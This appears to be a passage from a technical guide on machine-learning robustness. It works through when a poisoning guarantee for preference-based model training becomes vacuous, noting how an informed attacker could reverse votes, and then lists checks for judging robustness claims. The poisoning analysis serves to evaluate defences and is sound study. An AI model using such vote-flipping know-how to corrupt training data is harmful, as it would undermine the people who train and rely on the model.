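For n = 50,000, b = 10 and m = 10, the bound is 0.37. However, the constant appears too small. If each preference is equally likely to favour either model, an informed attacker can reverse a single vote with probability about 4m/√(2πn), which would raise the bound to 0.71. Even with the published constant, the bound is vacuous for 200 comparisons and a single altered preference in each. The method improved performance on mathematics benchmarks with a few hundred model evaluations, so a budget large enough to be useful can be too large for the poisoning guarantee to be informative.

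### Checking a robustness claim

The following checks help when reading a paper that calls a model robust:

- Identify what changes: the training labels, the test inputs, the test distribution, or rare and triggered inputs. Evidence about one does not establish robustness to another.
- Check whether the result is an average. An average error of 3% allows an error of 30% in a group that makes up a tenth of the data.
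- For perturbed inputs, find the radius and the way the paper measures distance. If the guarantee uses a Lipschitz constant, check that it is a proven upper bound and divide it by the margin.
- Separate tests from certificates. An attack that fails to fool a model does not rule out a better attack.
- Convert the permitted share of poisoned data into a number of examples, and check whether the limit applies to each batch or to the whole data set.
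- Find out whether the model fitted its wrong labels. If it did, a good clean test score is weak evidence about perturbed or shifted inputs.
- Look for the accuracy without an attack and the cost of training, and compare both with a simple baseline such as early stopping.
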